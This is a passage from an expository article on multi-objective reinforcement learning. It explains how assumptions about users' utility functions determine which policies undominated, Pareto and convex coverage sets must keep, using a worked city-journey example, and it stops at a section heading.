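# Utility-class assumptions behind Pareto, convex and other coverage sets in multi-objective reinforcement learning

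## Policies, value vectors and utility functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes a single score. Multi-objective reinforcement learning scores the program on several quantities at once, such as the speed and comfort of a journey. Usually no single policy is best for everyone, because people disagree about how much of one quantity to give up for another. Many methods therefore produce a set of policies and let the user choose.

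A coverage set contains a best policy for every user whose preferences belong to a class that the designers assumed beforehand. They may assume that every user trades the objectives at fixed rates, or only that every user likes more of each. If a user's preferences fall outside the assumed class, the set may not contain the policy she would have picked. To see when this happens, we first need to define the value of a policy when there are several objectives, and what it means to prefer one such value to another.

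### From one reward to several

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At every step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) illustrates this with a traffic signal. The state is the length of the queue in each lane, the actions are the signal phases, and the reward is minus the number of waiting cars. Without being told which phase is right, the learning algorithm tries phases, records what follows, and shifts the policy towards whatever brings more reward over the long run.

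A signal trained on queues alone may switch so quickly that it endangers pedestrians. Röpke's remedy is to make the reward a pair of numbers, minus the delay and a safety score. The general model for such problems is the multi-objective Markov decision process. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, build it from six parts:

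- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a distribution $\mu$ over starting states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later;
- a reward function $\mathbf{R}$, which gives a vector of $d$ numbers after every step, one for each of $d \geq 2$ objectives.

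Only the last part differs from the single-objective model, where the reward is one number.

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. It is deterministic if it gives one action probability 1 in every state, and stochastic otherwise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while some policies also depend on a memory, for example of the reward collected so far.

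Run a policy once and add up the rewards. The result is the return vector:

$$\mathbf{G}^{\pi} = \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\,\mathbf{r}_{k+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of (0, 10) at the third step adds (0, 8.1) to the total. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers typically drop the discount and take the plain sum for tasks that end after a certain number of steps.

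The return vector is random. The same policy can meet light traffic one day and a jam the next. Its average over all possible runs is the value vector:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \mu}\left[\,\mathbf{G}^{\pi}\,\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and $s_0 \sim \mu$ means that the starting state $s_0$ comes from the distribution $\mu$.

If a policy returns (7, 2) on half its runs and (5, 4) on the other half, its value vector is (6, 3), although no run returns (6, 3).

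In the standard single-objective problem, some policy is best from every starting state, so it is best whatever the starting distribution $\mu$ in the formula. Roijers and colleagues warn that this fails with several objectives, where a policy can belong in the returned set under one starting distribution but not under another.

### Four ways across a city

A service that plans journeys across a city might score its policies on speed and comfort, where higher is better for both. Quantities that people want less of can be negated so that higher is better for them too. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) does this for a commuter who can take a taxi (cost 20, time 10) or a train (cost 5, time 30), which become (−20, −10) and (−5, −30).

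Suppose the journey planner has four deterministic policies to choose from, with these value vectors (speed first, comfort second):

- A = (10, 1) always takes the next connection, however crowded.
- B = (4, 4) skips the worst crowds and otherwise keeps moving.
- C = (1, 10) waits for a quiet carriage and a seat, every time.
- D = (3, 3) behaves much like B but picks worse places to change.

If speed is plotted on the horizontal axis and comfort on the vertical axis, A lies far to the right, near the horizontal axis, and C lies high up, near the vertical axis. B and D lie on the diagonal between them, fairly near the origin, with D one unit to the left of B and one unit below it. A straight line from A to C passes above both points and crosses the diagonal at (5.5, 5.5).

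Which is best? One comparison is easy. B is faster than D and more comfortable than D, so nobody who likes speed and comfort has a reason to take D while B is on offer. The name for this relation is Pareto dominance: one vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \text{ for at least one } j.$$

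Of the six pairs that the four policies form, dominance ranks only one, placing B above D. A scores higher than B on speed but lower on comfort, while C scores higher than B on comfort but lower on speed. Neither A nor C dominates D, because D scores higher than A on comfort (3 against 1) and higher than C on speed (3 against 1).

Value vectors are only partially ordered, meaning that two vectors can differ without either being better. Of two unequal numbers, one is always larger, so "find the policy with the highest value" fully specifies the task when values are single numbers. When neither vector is better, choosing between them requires information about what somebody wants. More training data or more accurate estimates of the vectors would not help, since the numbers in the example are already exact.

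### What a utility function adds

A utility function $u$ turns a vector of objective values into one number that expresses how good the vector is for a particular user. (Older papers call it a scalarisation function.) Once every policy has a single number, any two policies are comparable again and the order is complete, apart from ties. Three passengers with three different functions would rank the four policies like this:

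| Policy | (speed, comfort) | 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × comfort | 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × comfort | speed × comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | **7.3** | 3.7 | 10 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | **16** |
| C | (1, 10) | 3.7 | **7.3** | 10 |
| D | (3, 3) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9 |

The first passenger is in a hurry and takes A, while the second has a bad back and takes C. The third multiplies the scores, which penalizes a journey that is very bad in either respect, and takes B. All three choices are reasonable, and the value vectors alone give no reason to prefer one over another.

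D comes last in every column partly by chance. A passenger who cares almost entirely about the worse of the two scores would rank D above both A and C. But no passenger who counts both more speed and more comfort as improvements could rank D above B.

Röpke assumes only that a user chooses from a list of options as though she were following a utility function. The method need not know the function, and the user need not be able to write it down. The assumption is still substantive, because a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, and a committee that votes on pairs of options can easily end up with cyclic preferences like these.

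Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) stress in *It's a matter of timescale* that a utility function determines a best policy only once we also specify what to apply it to, for instance the average over many runs or each run separately. Most work in the field applies it to the average, so unless stated otherwise, the utility of a policy $\pi$ means $u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})$, the utility of its value vector.

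### Why return a set at all

If every user's $u$ were known before training, a designer could try to optimise it directly without computing a coverage set. Some researchers think designers should always do this, combining the objectives into one number and then using standard single-objective methods. Roijers and colleagues trace this view to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

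In practice, an engineer usually combines the objectives by guessing some rewards and penalties, training the agent, watching what it does, and adjusting the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer sees only the policies her guesses happened to produce, and may miss a much better one. They add that the effect of changing a reward is hard to predict. For example, doubling the reward for electricity in a power system need not double the electricity. As evidence, they cite two studies of a wet clutch, a device that should engage both fast and smoothly. The first used a single combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found better policies. This evidence comes from one machine, and it shows only that a better policy can exist when the results already seem acceptable.

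Their objection about who decides is stronger. An engineer who writes a single reward for a reservoir has to decide how much flood risk to accept in exchange for hydropower. That decision belongs to a government, and people who live near the reservoir would presumably want to know that someone has made it.

Designers sometimes cannot or should not fix the utility function before training. The survey by Roijers and colleagues and the later guide by Hayes and colleagues group these situations by what happens between training and use.

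In the unknown utility scenario, the utility function becomes known only after planning. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that must keep down both travel times and pollution, where the operator buys pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Replanning the whole network every morning would take too long, so the operator computes in advance a set that contains a best policy for any price, and each day selects the one that is best at the current price.

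In the decision support scenario, the utility function never becomes available. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a patient with a serious illness, who would struggle to state in advance how many points of side effects equal one point of cure. Roijers and colleagues grant defenders of a single reward that such a number is always available in principle. Economists can, for example, price a view spoiled by a new railway line from the fall in nearby house prices. But they object that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among real alternatives, which is why decision analysts normally show the alternatives first and ask about preferences afterwards. This seems right, and it is probably the best argument for returning a set to a person.

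Priorities can also change after training. Military procurement takes decades, for example, and a newly elected government may have different priorities from the last. A single policy would need retraining after each change and would make poor decisions while it adapted, whereas a ready-made set lets the new government switch policies. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that switching also has costs, such as cancelled orders, idle factories and retrained crews. Users may also change their minds when they review a chosen policy before using it. Sometimes the review reveals an objective that everybody had missed. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a traffic system keeps total pollution low but concentrates it around a school, so the designers split pollution into two objectives and train again.

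Hayes and colleagues list two further scenarios that need only one policy. In the first, the designers know the utility function from the start. In the second, the agent questions the user during training until it can work out what she wants.

### From a user's preferences to a set of policies

An older habit in the field was to declare in advance that the answer to any multi-objective problem is the set of all undominated policies. Hayes and colleagues recommend working backwards from the user instead. Their procedure has five steps:

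1. Gather everything known about the user's utility. If the objectives are goods that she will sell on an open market, her utility is typically a sum of quantities times prices, which is a great deal to know. For the journey planner it may be no more than "faster is better and so is more comfortable".
2. Decide which policies are allowed. Randomising between routes may be harmless, while patients would probably object to a doctor who draws their medicine by lot.
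3. Derive from steps 1 and 2 which set of policies is sufficient. This is a coverage set, roughly a set that holds a best policy for every utility function still in play.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that finds such a set.
5. Give the user a way to select. A handful of value vectors fits on a page. For a large or continuous set, the system can ask her to compare pairs of options and build a statistical model of her utility from the answers.

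Designers can take the first two steps in either order or at the same time, but the third depends on both. Knowing more in step 1 makes the set smaller and reduces the computation needed for training. If designers know nothing, the set is as large as possible. Roijers and colleagues observe that without at least the assumption that more is better, an algorithm cannot safely discard any policy, not even D, because some passenger's ideal journey might be exactly (3, 3).

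The opposite risk arises when the designers assume more in step 1 than anybody knows. If they assume that passengers trade speed for comfort at a fixed rate, and the third passenger in the table does not, the algorithm may drop B before she sees the list. She can then choose only between A and C, however well the designers handle step 5.

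## What it means for a set of policies to cover a class of users

Leaving B off the passenger's list is a mistake only if somebody could want B, which depends on the utility functions the designers treat as possible. An exact definition of a sufficient set therefore has to refer to that collection of functions, called the utility class and written $\mathcal{U}$. The set of policies the designers allow is written $\Pi$.

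### Two definitions

The undominated set contains every policy that is best for at least one function in the class, where a tie for first place counts as best:

$$\mathrm{Und}(\Pi, \mathcal{U}) = \left\{\, \pi \in \Pi \;:\; \exists u \in \mathcal{U} \;\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi, \;\; u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \geq u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) \,\right\}$$

The term "undominated set" is easily confused with Pareto dominance. When $\mathcal{U}$ contains only weighted sums with positive weights, the undominated set excludes B even though no journey Pareto-dominates it, because at least one of A and C has higher utility than B for any choice of weights.

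A coverage set for $\mathcal{U}$ is a set $S$ that meets two conditions:

$$S \subseteq \mathrm{Und}(\Pi, \mathcal{U}) \quad \text{and} \quad \forall u \in \mathcal{U} \;\; \exists \pi \in S \;\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi, \;\; u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \geq u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'})$$

The second condition ensures that $S$ contains a best policy for every user whose utility function is in $\mathcal{U}$. The first condition only excludes policies that no such user would rank first. Some of the arguments below rely on the second condition alone, so we say that $S$ *covers* $\mathcal{U}$ whenever it holds.

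Both definitions go back to Roijers and colleagues, who credit the name "coverage set" to Becker, Zilberstein, Lesser and Goldman (2003). In their version, the designers fix a formula $f$ with adjustable weights $\mathbf{w}$, and the class consists of all the functions obtained by varying the weights. Hayes and colleagues later replaced the formula and its weights with "there exists a utility function $u$" and "for every $u$". This notation is tidier but no longer specifies the class, so the reader has to work out from the surrounding text which utility functions are allowed.

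### Why the class cannot contain every function

Taken literally, "there exists a utility function" allows every utility function, including one that gives every vector the value 0. Under that function, all policies tie for first place, so the undominated set is the whole of $\Pi$. Another allowed function is minus speed minus comfort, which rewards slow, uncomfortable journeys. It scores D at −6, B at −8, and A and C at −11 each, so D becomes the best journey.

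The constant function enlarges the undominated set but adds nothing to a coverage set, since any policy satisfies a user who is indifferent to everything. Roijers and colleagues use this function to show that designers can weaken "more is always better" to "more is never worse" and still return the same policies. The reversed function adds D to the coverage set, as would the passenger whose ideal journey is exactly (3, 3). Any value vector could be some user's only ideal, so a set that covers all functions needs at least one policy for every distinct value vector.

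This is harmless with four journeys, but a problem with 20 states and three actions in each has $3^{20}$ deterministic stationary policies, about 3.5 billion. An algorithm that may remove only duplicates is impractical at that scale.

### Several sets can cover the same class

Coverage sets are usually not unique, unlike the undominated set. The simplest reason is that different policies can have the same value. If a second route across the city is also worth (10, 1), a coverage set needs only one of the two routes, and either will do.

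Policies with different value vectors can also be redundant. A fifth journey E, with value (5.5, 5.5), would lie on the line from A to C. Under a weighted sum, E is optimal only when the weights are equal, and A and C then tie with it at 5.5. Both {A, C} and {A, C, E} are therefore coverage sets for weighted sums.

Designers normally want the smaller set, which takes less computation and is easier to choose from. Roijers and colleagues warn that finding the smallest coverage set may be harder than finding one smaller than the undominated set. The original four journeys show one reason. Suppose the class has only two passengers, one who cares only about comfort and one who cares only about speed, and neither values any improvement above 4. The comfort-minded passenger is equally happy with B and C, and the speed-minded passenger with A and B. The set {A, C} covers both passengers, and removing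 either journey would leave one of them worse off, even though B alone would satisfy both. So an algorithm that deletes redundant policies one at a time can stop before it reaches the smallest set.

A minimal set can, however, serve users outside the assumed class poorly. The third passenger of the earlier table, who multiplies speed by comfort, would score E at 30.25 and A and C at 10 each. If E is dropped, she loses two thirds of her utility, while users with weighted sums lose nothing. Designers who are confident in their class should drop E, but if they chose the class for convenience, keeping E takes little effort and protects users like her.

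### Wider classes need larger sets

Let one class $\mathcal{U}$ lie inside another, $\mathcal{U}'$. Then

$$\mathcal{U} \subseteq \mathcal{U}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Und}(\Pi, \mathcal{U}) \subseteq \mathrm{Und}(\Pi, \mathcal{U}')$$

To prove this, take any policy in the undominated set for $\mathcal{U}$. By definition, some function $u$ in $\mathcal{U}$ ranks it first. This $u$ also belongs to $\mathcal{U}'$, so the policy is also in the undominated set for $\mathcal{U}'$.

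The second half of the result is that any set $S$ that covers $\mathcal{U}'$ also covers the smaller class $\mathcal{U}$, because $S$ contains a best policy for every function in $\mathcal{U}'$. $S$ may not be a coverage set for $\mathcal{U}$ in the strict sense, because it may contain policies that only the additional users in $\mathcal{U}'$ would choose. Deleting every policy outside $\mathrm{Und}(\Pi, \mathcal{U})$ fixes this. The remaining policies still cover $\mathcal{U}$, since $\mathrm{Und}(\Pi, \mathcal{U})$ by definition contains every best policy for each function in $\mathcal{U}$.

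For the journey planner, four nested classes give:

| Utility class | Undominated set |
|---|---|
| only 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × comfort | A |
| all weighted sums with positive weights | A, C |
| all increasing functions | A, B, C |
| all functions | A, B, C, D |

Widening the class of users does not always add a policy to the coverage set. The set for the hurried passenger and the passenger with the bad back is {A, C}, and it stays the same after adding the infinitely many other weighted sums.

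### Which class does a given set cover?

So far the class came first and the set followed. The reverse question applies to any method that returns a list of policies, whatever its designers had in mind. Given a returned set $S$, for which utility functions does it lose nothing? Collect them all:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\max}(S, \Pi) = \left\{\, u \;:\; \exists \pi \in S \;\; \forall \pi' \in \Pi, \;\; u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \geq u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) \,\right\}$$

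$\mathcal{U}_{\max}(S, \Pi)$ is the largest class that $S$ covers. $S$ covers it by construction, and any user whose utility function lies outside it would do strictly better with some policy that is not in $S$. Therefore, $S$ covers a class $\mathcal{U}$ exactly when $\mathcal{U} \subseteq \mathcal{U}_{\max}(S, \Pi)$.

For {A, B, C}, the largest class contains every function except those that put D strictly above the other three journeys. This class includes all increasing functions and some others, such as that of a passenger who gets motion sick and wants a speed as close to 4 as possible, since she takes B. For {A, C}, the largest class contains every function that ranks A or C at least as high as both B and D. The largest class depends on $\Pi$ as well as on $S$, so the same list of journeys may cover fewer passengers if the city opens a new line.

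A method therefore commits its users to a utility class even if its designers never name one, and many don't. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) sets the learning goal as finding the policies that no other policy dominates, without including a utility class in the definition. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, observes that researchers usually define the Pareto front this way, and that the definition is equivalent to one stated in terms of strictly increasing utility functions. Röpke is more careful than most and describes the front as capturing efficient trade-offs "for certain decision-makers".

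For other methods, researchers state the utility class but choose it for engineering convenience. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that weighted sums are simple to implement, because they turn the problem into an ordinary single-objective one, but may fail to capture the intended behaviour. Researchers can use weighted sums without believing that they describe every user's preferences. But if they present the resulting set as sufficient, that claim is true only if every user's utility function lies in $\mathcal{U}_{\max}(S, \Pi)$.

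### Users outside the assumed class

A guarantee for weighted sums does not cover a passenger who scores journeys another way, though she may still lose nothing. For example, a passenger who adds the square roots of speed and comfort scores A at $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{1} \approx 4.16$, the same as C, and B at exactly 4, so she loses nothing when the algorithm drops B. A passenger who adds the logarithms instead scores B at 2.77 and A and C at 2.30, so she does lose. Whether {A, C} is enough for a passenger outside the assumed class depends on the speed and comfort of the available journeys as well as on her formula.

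There is one family of outside users whom the designers can count on covering. Suppose $S$ contains a best policy for $u$, and let $h$ be any increasing function of a single number. Then

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \geq u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) \;\Rightarrow\; h\big(u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\big) \geq h\big(u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'})\big)$$

so the policy that was best for $u$ is also best for $h(u)$. A set that covers all weighted sums thus covers their squares (when the scores are positive), logarithms and exponentials too. Rodriguez-Soto proves a version of this for weighted sums with a constant added. The result is useful because people rarely know the scale of their own satisfaction. A passenger who weighs speed and comfort at 0.7 to 0.3 but finds that each further point excites her less is still covered. The logarithm passenger gets no help from it, because her function is a transformation of speed times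 comfort, which the list {A, C} did not cover in the first place.

All this relies on applying utility to a policy's average result, which is called scalarised expected returns (SER). Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the user instead applies utility to each run and then averages, and a strictly increasing transformation of utility can change which policy is best. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with a single reward. One action gives 30 or 10 with equal chance, 20 on average, and the other always gives 19. Any strictly increasing function of the average ranks the first action higher. But his example function turns 30 into 300, 10 into 10 and 19 into 181, so when it is applied to each run, the first action averages 155 and the second, at 181, is better. Coverage sets can still be defined under ESR, and *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) does this by comparing whole distributions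 of returns.

### When there is no best policy to include

The definition of a coverage set assumes that each user has a best policy. A user choosing among four journeys always has one, since a list of four numbers has a largest, but a user choosing among infinitely many policies may not. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024) gives an example with one decision between two actions worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). A policy that picks the first with probability $p$ has the value vector $(p, 1-p)$. The utility of a value vector $(x, y)$ is $1/|x - y|$, except that it is 0 when $x = y$. The utility is 50 at $p = 0.49$ and 500 at $p = 0.499$. It keeps growing without limit as $p$ approaches 0.5 but is 0 at $p = 0.5$ itself, so for every policy there is a better one.

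They call this function strictly increasing, which is true on the example's attainable vectors only because none of them dominates another. It is not true in general, since the function scores (2, 0) below (1, 0). Rodriguez-Soto's later paper fixes this with a function that increases everywhere, $x/2 + y$ plus a bonus of 1 whenever $x$ is above 0. Its value is $2 - p/2$ for any positive $p$ but only 1 at $p = 0$. The user therefore wants the smallest positive $p$, which does not exist.

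Strictly, then, no set of policies covers a class that contains this function, not even the set of all policies. Roijers and colleagues' remark that the undominated set is automatically a coverage set therefore holds only if every function in the class has an optimum. Continuity guarantees one in a problem with finitely many states and actions, because the attainable value vectors form a closed and bounded region, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on such a region. In practice the gap is small, since the user above can get 1.99 out of an unreachable 2 by setting $p = 0.02$. Some discontinuous functions also have an optimum. If the rest of the function is continuous, a bonus for a speed of "at least 5" leaves a best policy in place, whereas a bonus for "more than 5" can remove it.

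Some preferences have no utility function. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the standard example, a lexicographic preference, such as that of a passenger who puts speed first and considers comfort only to break ties. No utility function reproduces her entire ranking over a continuous range of vectors, but coverage depends only on her first choice. Among the four journeys, that is A, which also scores highest on 0.9 × speed + 0.1 × comfort, so she loses nothing if the designers cover weighted sums.

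A policy that is best at the start of a task can stop being best partway through. In another of their examples, the first step gives a reward of (1, 0), and the agent then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The utility function is $\sqrt{x^2 + 1} + y/20$. Over the whole task, the second option has the higher utility, 4.17 against 4.16. If the user counts only the rewards that remain after the first step, the first option is better, by 3.24 to 3.21, and randomising between them does not help. Rodriguez-Soto calls policies of this kind contradictory and wants algorithms to check for them in every state. The contradiction disappears if the user keeps counting the (1, 0) she has already received. A passenger judging her whole journey would surely do so, but a new government that inherits a half-finished procurement plan might reasonably count only what is still to come.

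## Increasing utility and the Pareto coverage set

If designers know only that passengers like speed and comfort, they can safely remove only D from the list of journeys. More generally, for any finite collection of value vectors, users with increasing utility functions never need a dominated policy, and every undominated policy is the best choice under some increasing utility function. The Pareto coverage set (PCS) keeps one policy for each undominated value vector.

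"Increasing" can mean strictly or weakly increasing. A utility function $u$ is strictly increasing if $u(\mathbf{v}) > u(\mathbf{v}')$ whenever $\mathbf{v}$ dominates $\mathbf{v}'$, and weakly increasing if dominance guarantees only $u(\mathbf{v}) \geq u(\mathbf{v}')$.

### Nobody needs a dominated policy

Suppose a user has a weakly increasing utility function $u$, and her best policy has the value vector $\mathbf{v}$. Among the value vectors of policies that are at least as good as $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective, let $\mathbf{w}$ be one with the largest sum of objective values. No policy dominates $\mathbf{w}$, because a dominating vector would also be at least as good as $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective and would have a larger sum. Since $u$ is weakly increasing, $u(\mathbf{w}) \geq u(\mathbf{v})$. So $\mathbf{w}$ is also best for her, and the PCS contains a policy with that value.

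Only D and B are at least as good as D in every objective. D's values sum to 6 and B's to 8, so the argument leads to B. If $u$ is strictly increasing, a dominated policy cannot have the highest utility, even in a tie.

The argument also gives a practical way to search for Pareto-optimal policies. Röpke shows that whenever some policy meets a chosen minimum for every objective, maximising the sum of the objectives over all such policies finds a Pareto-optimal one.

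### Every undominated policy has a user

For the other direction, we need a strictly increasing function that ranks B first. The smaller of the two values plus a small multiple of their sum will do:

$$u_B(\text{speed}, \text{comfort}) = \min(\text{speed}, \text{comfort}) + 0.01 \times (\text{speed} + \text{comfort})$$

Adding 0.01 times the sum of the two values to their minimum gives B a score of 4.08, D 3.06, and A and C 1.11 each. B ranks first because its minimum is the largest. The sum makes the function strictly increasing, because improving only the larger value leaves the minimum unchanged but raises the sum. Any positive weight on the sum below 1 would also rank B first, while at exactly 1, A, B and C all score 12.

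The same construction works for any Pareto-optimal vector $\mathbf{p}$ if we measure every objective from $\mathbf{p}$:

$$u_{\mathbf{p}}(\mathbf{v}) = \min_i (v_i - p_i) + \beta \sum_i (v_i - p_i)$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ scores 0. Any other vector in the collection falls short of $\mathbf{p}$ on at least one objective, since otherwise it would dominate $\mathbf{p}$, so its minimum is negative. In a finite collection, all these minimums are at most some $-\delta < 0$, and all the sums are at most some $M$. If $M$ is positive, any positive $\beta$ below $\delta / M$ gives every other vector a score of at most $-\delta + \beta M < 0$, so $\mathbf{p}$ alone has the highest score. If $M$ is not positive, any positive $\beta$ works. With A as $\mathbf{p}$, the minimums are −6 for B, −7 for D and −9 for C.

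With infinitely many vectors, the shortfalls can be arbitrarily small and there may be no suitable $\delta$, but a function with a jump still works. One such function is the sum of any strictly increasing function whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1 and a bonus of 1 for vectors that are at least as good as $\mathbf{p}$ on every objective. $\mathbf{p}$ is the only available vector that gets the bonus.

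Each undominated vector uniquely maximises some strictly increasing function, so a set that covers all such functions must include every undominated vector. The PCS is therefore unique, apart from the choice between policies with the same value. The coverage set for weighted sums was not unique, since {A, C} and {A, C, E} both qualified.

### What ties change

Suppose the planner finds a new journey F = (4, 6), which dominates B. A passenger who judges a journey only by the worse of its two scores gives both journeys a utility of 4. Her utility function is weakly increasing, and B ties for first place, so B is in the undominated set for weakly increasing functions even though F dominates it. Hayes and colleagues write that the Pareto front is the undominated set for "any monotonically increasing function", which is correct only if "increasing" means strictly increasing.

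This makes no difference to coverage, because F serves her as well as B does. It matters when an algorithm maximises her function and returns the first maximiser it finds. If that is B, other passengers lose two points of comfort with no gain on any other objective. B is only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no journey beats it on every objective at once. Adding a small multiple of the sum of the objectives to her function breaks the tie in favour of F, 4.10 to 4.08.

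### Chebyshev scalarisation

A designer who wants to reach B with an ordinary learning algorithm needs a family of functions with adjustable weights, as weighted sums have. Chebyshev scalarisation is the usual choice. It compares each policy with a reference point $\mathbf{z}$ that is better than anything attainable, multiplies the shortfall on each objective by a weight, and scores the policy by the worst result:

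$$\text{score}(\mathbf{v}) = \max_i \; w_i \, (z_i - v_i)$$

Lower scores are better. With $\mathbf{z} = (11, 11)$ and both weights at 0.5, A and C score 5, D scores 4 and B scores 3.5, so B is best. B remains best as long as the weight on speed is between about 0.41 and 0.59. Above that range A is best, and below it C is.

Every Pareto-optimal vector $\mathbf{p}$ can be reached with some choice of weights. Setting each weight in proportion to $1/(z_i - p_i)$ makes the weighted shortfalls of $\mathbf{p}$ all equal. Another vector can then match or beat the score of $\mathbf{p}$ only if it is at least as good on every objective, and no other available vector is. Negating the score gives a minimum of weighted values, much like the first part of $u_B$. It has the same problem with ties, and adding a multiple of the sum gives the augmented Chebyshev function, which Röpke uses.

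In 2013, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé brought Chebyshev scalarisation from evolutionary optimisation to reinforcement learning in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learned a separate estimate of future reward for each objective. It usually took the action with the lowest Chebyshev score and occasionally took a random one. The reference point was the best value seen so far on each objective plus a small constant.

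One of their two tests was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The ten treasures are more valuable the further away they are, and the best route to each is Pareto optimal. The compromises lie below the line between the extremes, as B does in the journey example. With a range of weights, the Chebyshev learner found eight of the ten optimal policies, and a learner using weighted sums found two. The other test was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley while minimizing time, accelerations and reversals. With 64 weight settings, the Chebyshev learner found 38 undominated policies and the weighted-sum learner found 25, out of 470 in the full Pareto set.

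These results show that the learner can find policies that weighted sums miss, but not that it reliably finds the best policy for a given user. It almost never reached the treasure worth 24, which lies one step short of a treasure worth 50. Van Moffaert and colleagues attribute this to weight steps of 0.1, which they consider too coarse. With the weights fixed at 0.4 for time and 0.6 for treasure, the learner produced six different policies, probably because the reference point and the estimates were still changing. They count this variety as an advantage, since it would give a robot more to choose from. But barring ties, only one of the six is best for a user with one fixed utility function, so returning any of the other five is an error.

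Choosing actions this way has a deeper problem because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, non-linear scoring breaks the additivity of rewards. Two steps worth (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have a minimum of 0, but their sum, (4, 4), has a minimum of 4. An agent that counts only the reward still to come can therefore choose badly, as in the earlier two-step task. Van Moffaert and colleagues assert that their algorithm converges, but give no proof. Röpke addresses the loss of additivity by giving the agent a record of the reward it has already collected. He tested three learning algorithms with that record and the augmented function inside a search method called IPRO, and two of them recovered the complete front of Deep Sea Treasure in all five runs.

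### When more is not better

Among the coverage sets in common use, the PCS serves the widest class of users, and *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes it as requiring minimal assumptions about utility. Increasing utility means that more reward on one objective should not make a user worse off if she loses nothing on the others. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call this "a natural assumption". It is true by definition if "reward" means whatever the user wants, but it can fail in practice, where the objectives are quantities that a designer chose to measure.

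Suppose a passenger stops caring about speed and comfort once each reaches 3. Her utility is flat from there on, so it is weakly increasing. She is indifferent between B and D, and the PCS covers her because it contains B. This holds only if speed and comfort beyond 3 don't lower her utility.

When the surplus does harm, the user has a target level. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, people who live on the shore of a reservoir want the water high enough for recreation and low enough to avoid floods. If the objective is the water level itself, higher is better only up to a point. Likewise, a passenger who wants a speed as close to 3 as possible would choose D, but D is not in the PCS, and the best option for her in the PCS is B. The designers can fix this by adding an objective equal to minus the distance between the speed and 3. D scores 0 on it, higher than any other journey, and so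 returns to the set. A passenger with a target of 2 would need another objective. Averages cause a further problem, because a lake that alternates between flood and drought can have a perfect average level. A user who judges single outcomes may even prefer a policy that another policy dominates on average.

An objective can have the wrong sign for some users. Suppose "comfort" measures how empty the carriage is, and a passenger who travels alone at night feels safer in a crowd. Her utility is speed minus twice comfort. Another journey, G = (9, 0), is a little slower than A and completely packed. A dominates G, so the PCS drops it, but she scores G at 9 and A at 8. If everybody felt as she does, the designers could reverse the sign. If passengers disagree, the designers have to include both comfort and minus comfort as objectives, and then one journey can dominate another only when the two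 are equally comfortable. No two of the original four journeys are equally comfortable, so D returns to the PCS. If passengers also disagree about the sign of speed, no vector dominates any other, and the designers must again allow all utility functions and can delete only duplicates.

Omitting an objective is worse, because widening the utility class does not help. A coverage set needs only one of the two routes with value (10, 1). Suppose the algorithm keeps the one with stairs at every change. A passenger in a wheelchair then loses the only fast journey she can make. Every function of speed and comfort gives the two routes the same utility, so even a set that covers all such functions can omit the route she needs. The algorithm can account for her preference only if the designers measure step-free access.

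Adding a missing objective is fairly safe. A policy that was undominated stays undominated unless another policy ties with it on all the old objectives and does better on the new one. But the designers have to notice that the objective is missing, and what people care about changes. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car built around speed, cost and comfort, whose owners later come to care about its environmental impact. In 2024 it reported no known work on reward vectors that gain new entries over time.

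### How large the set can get

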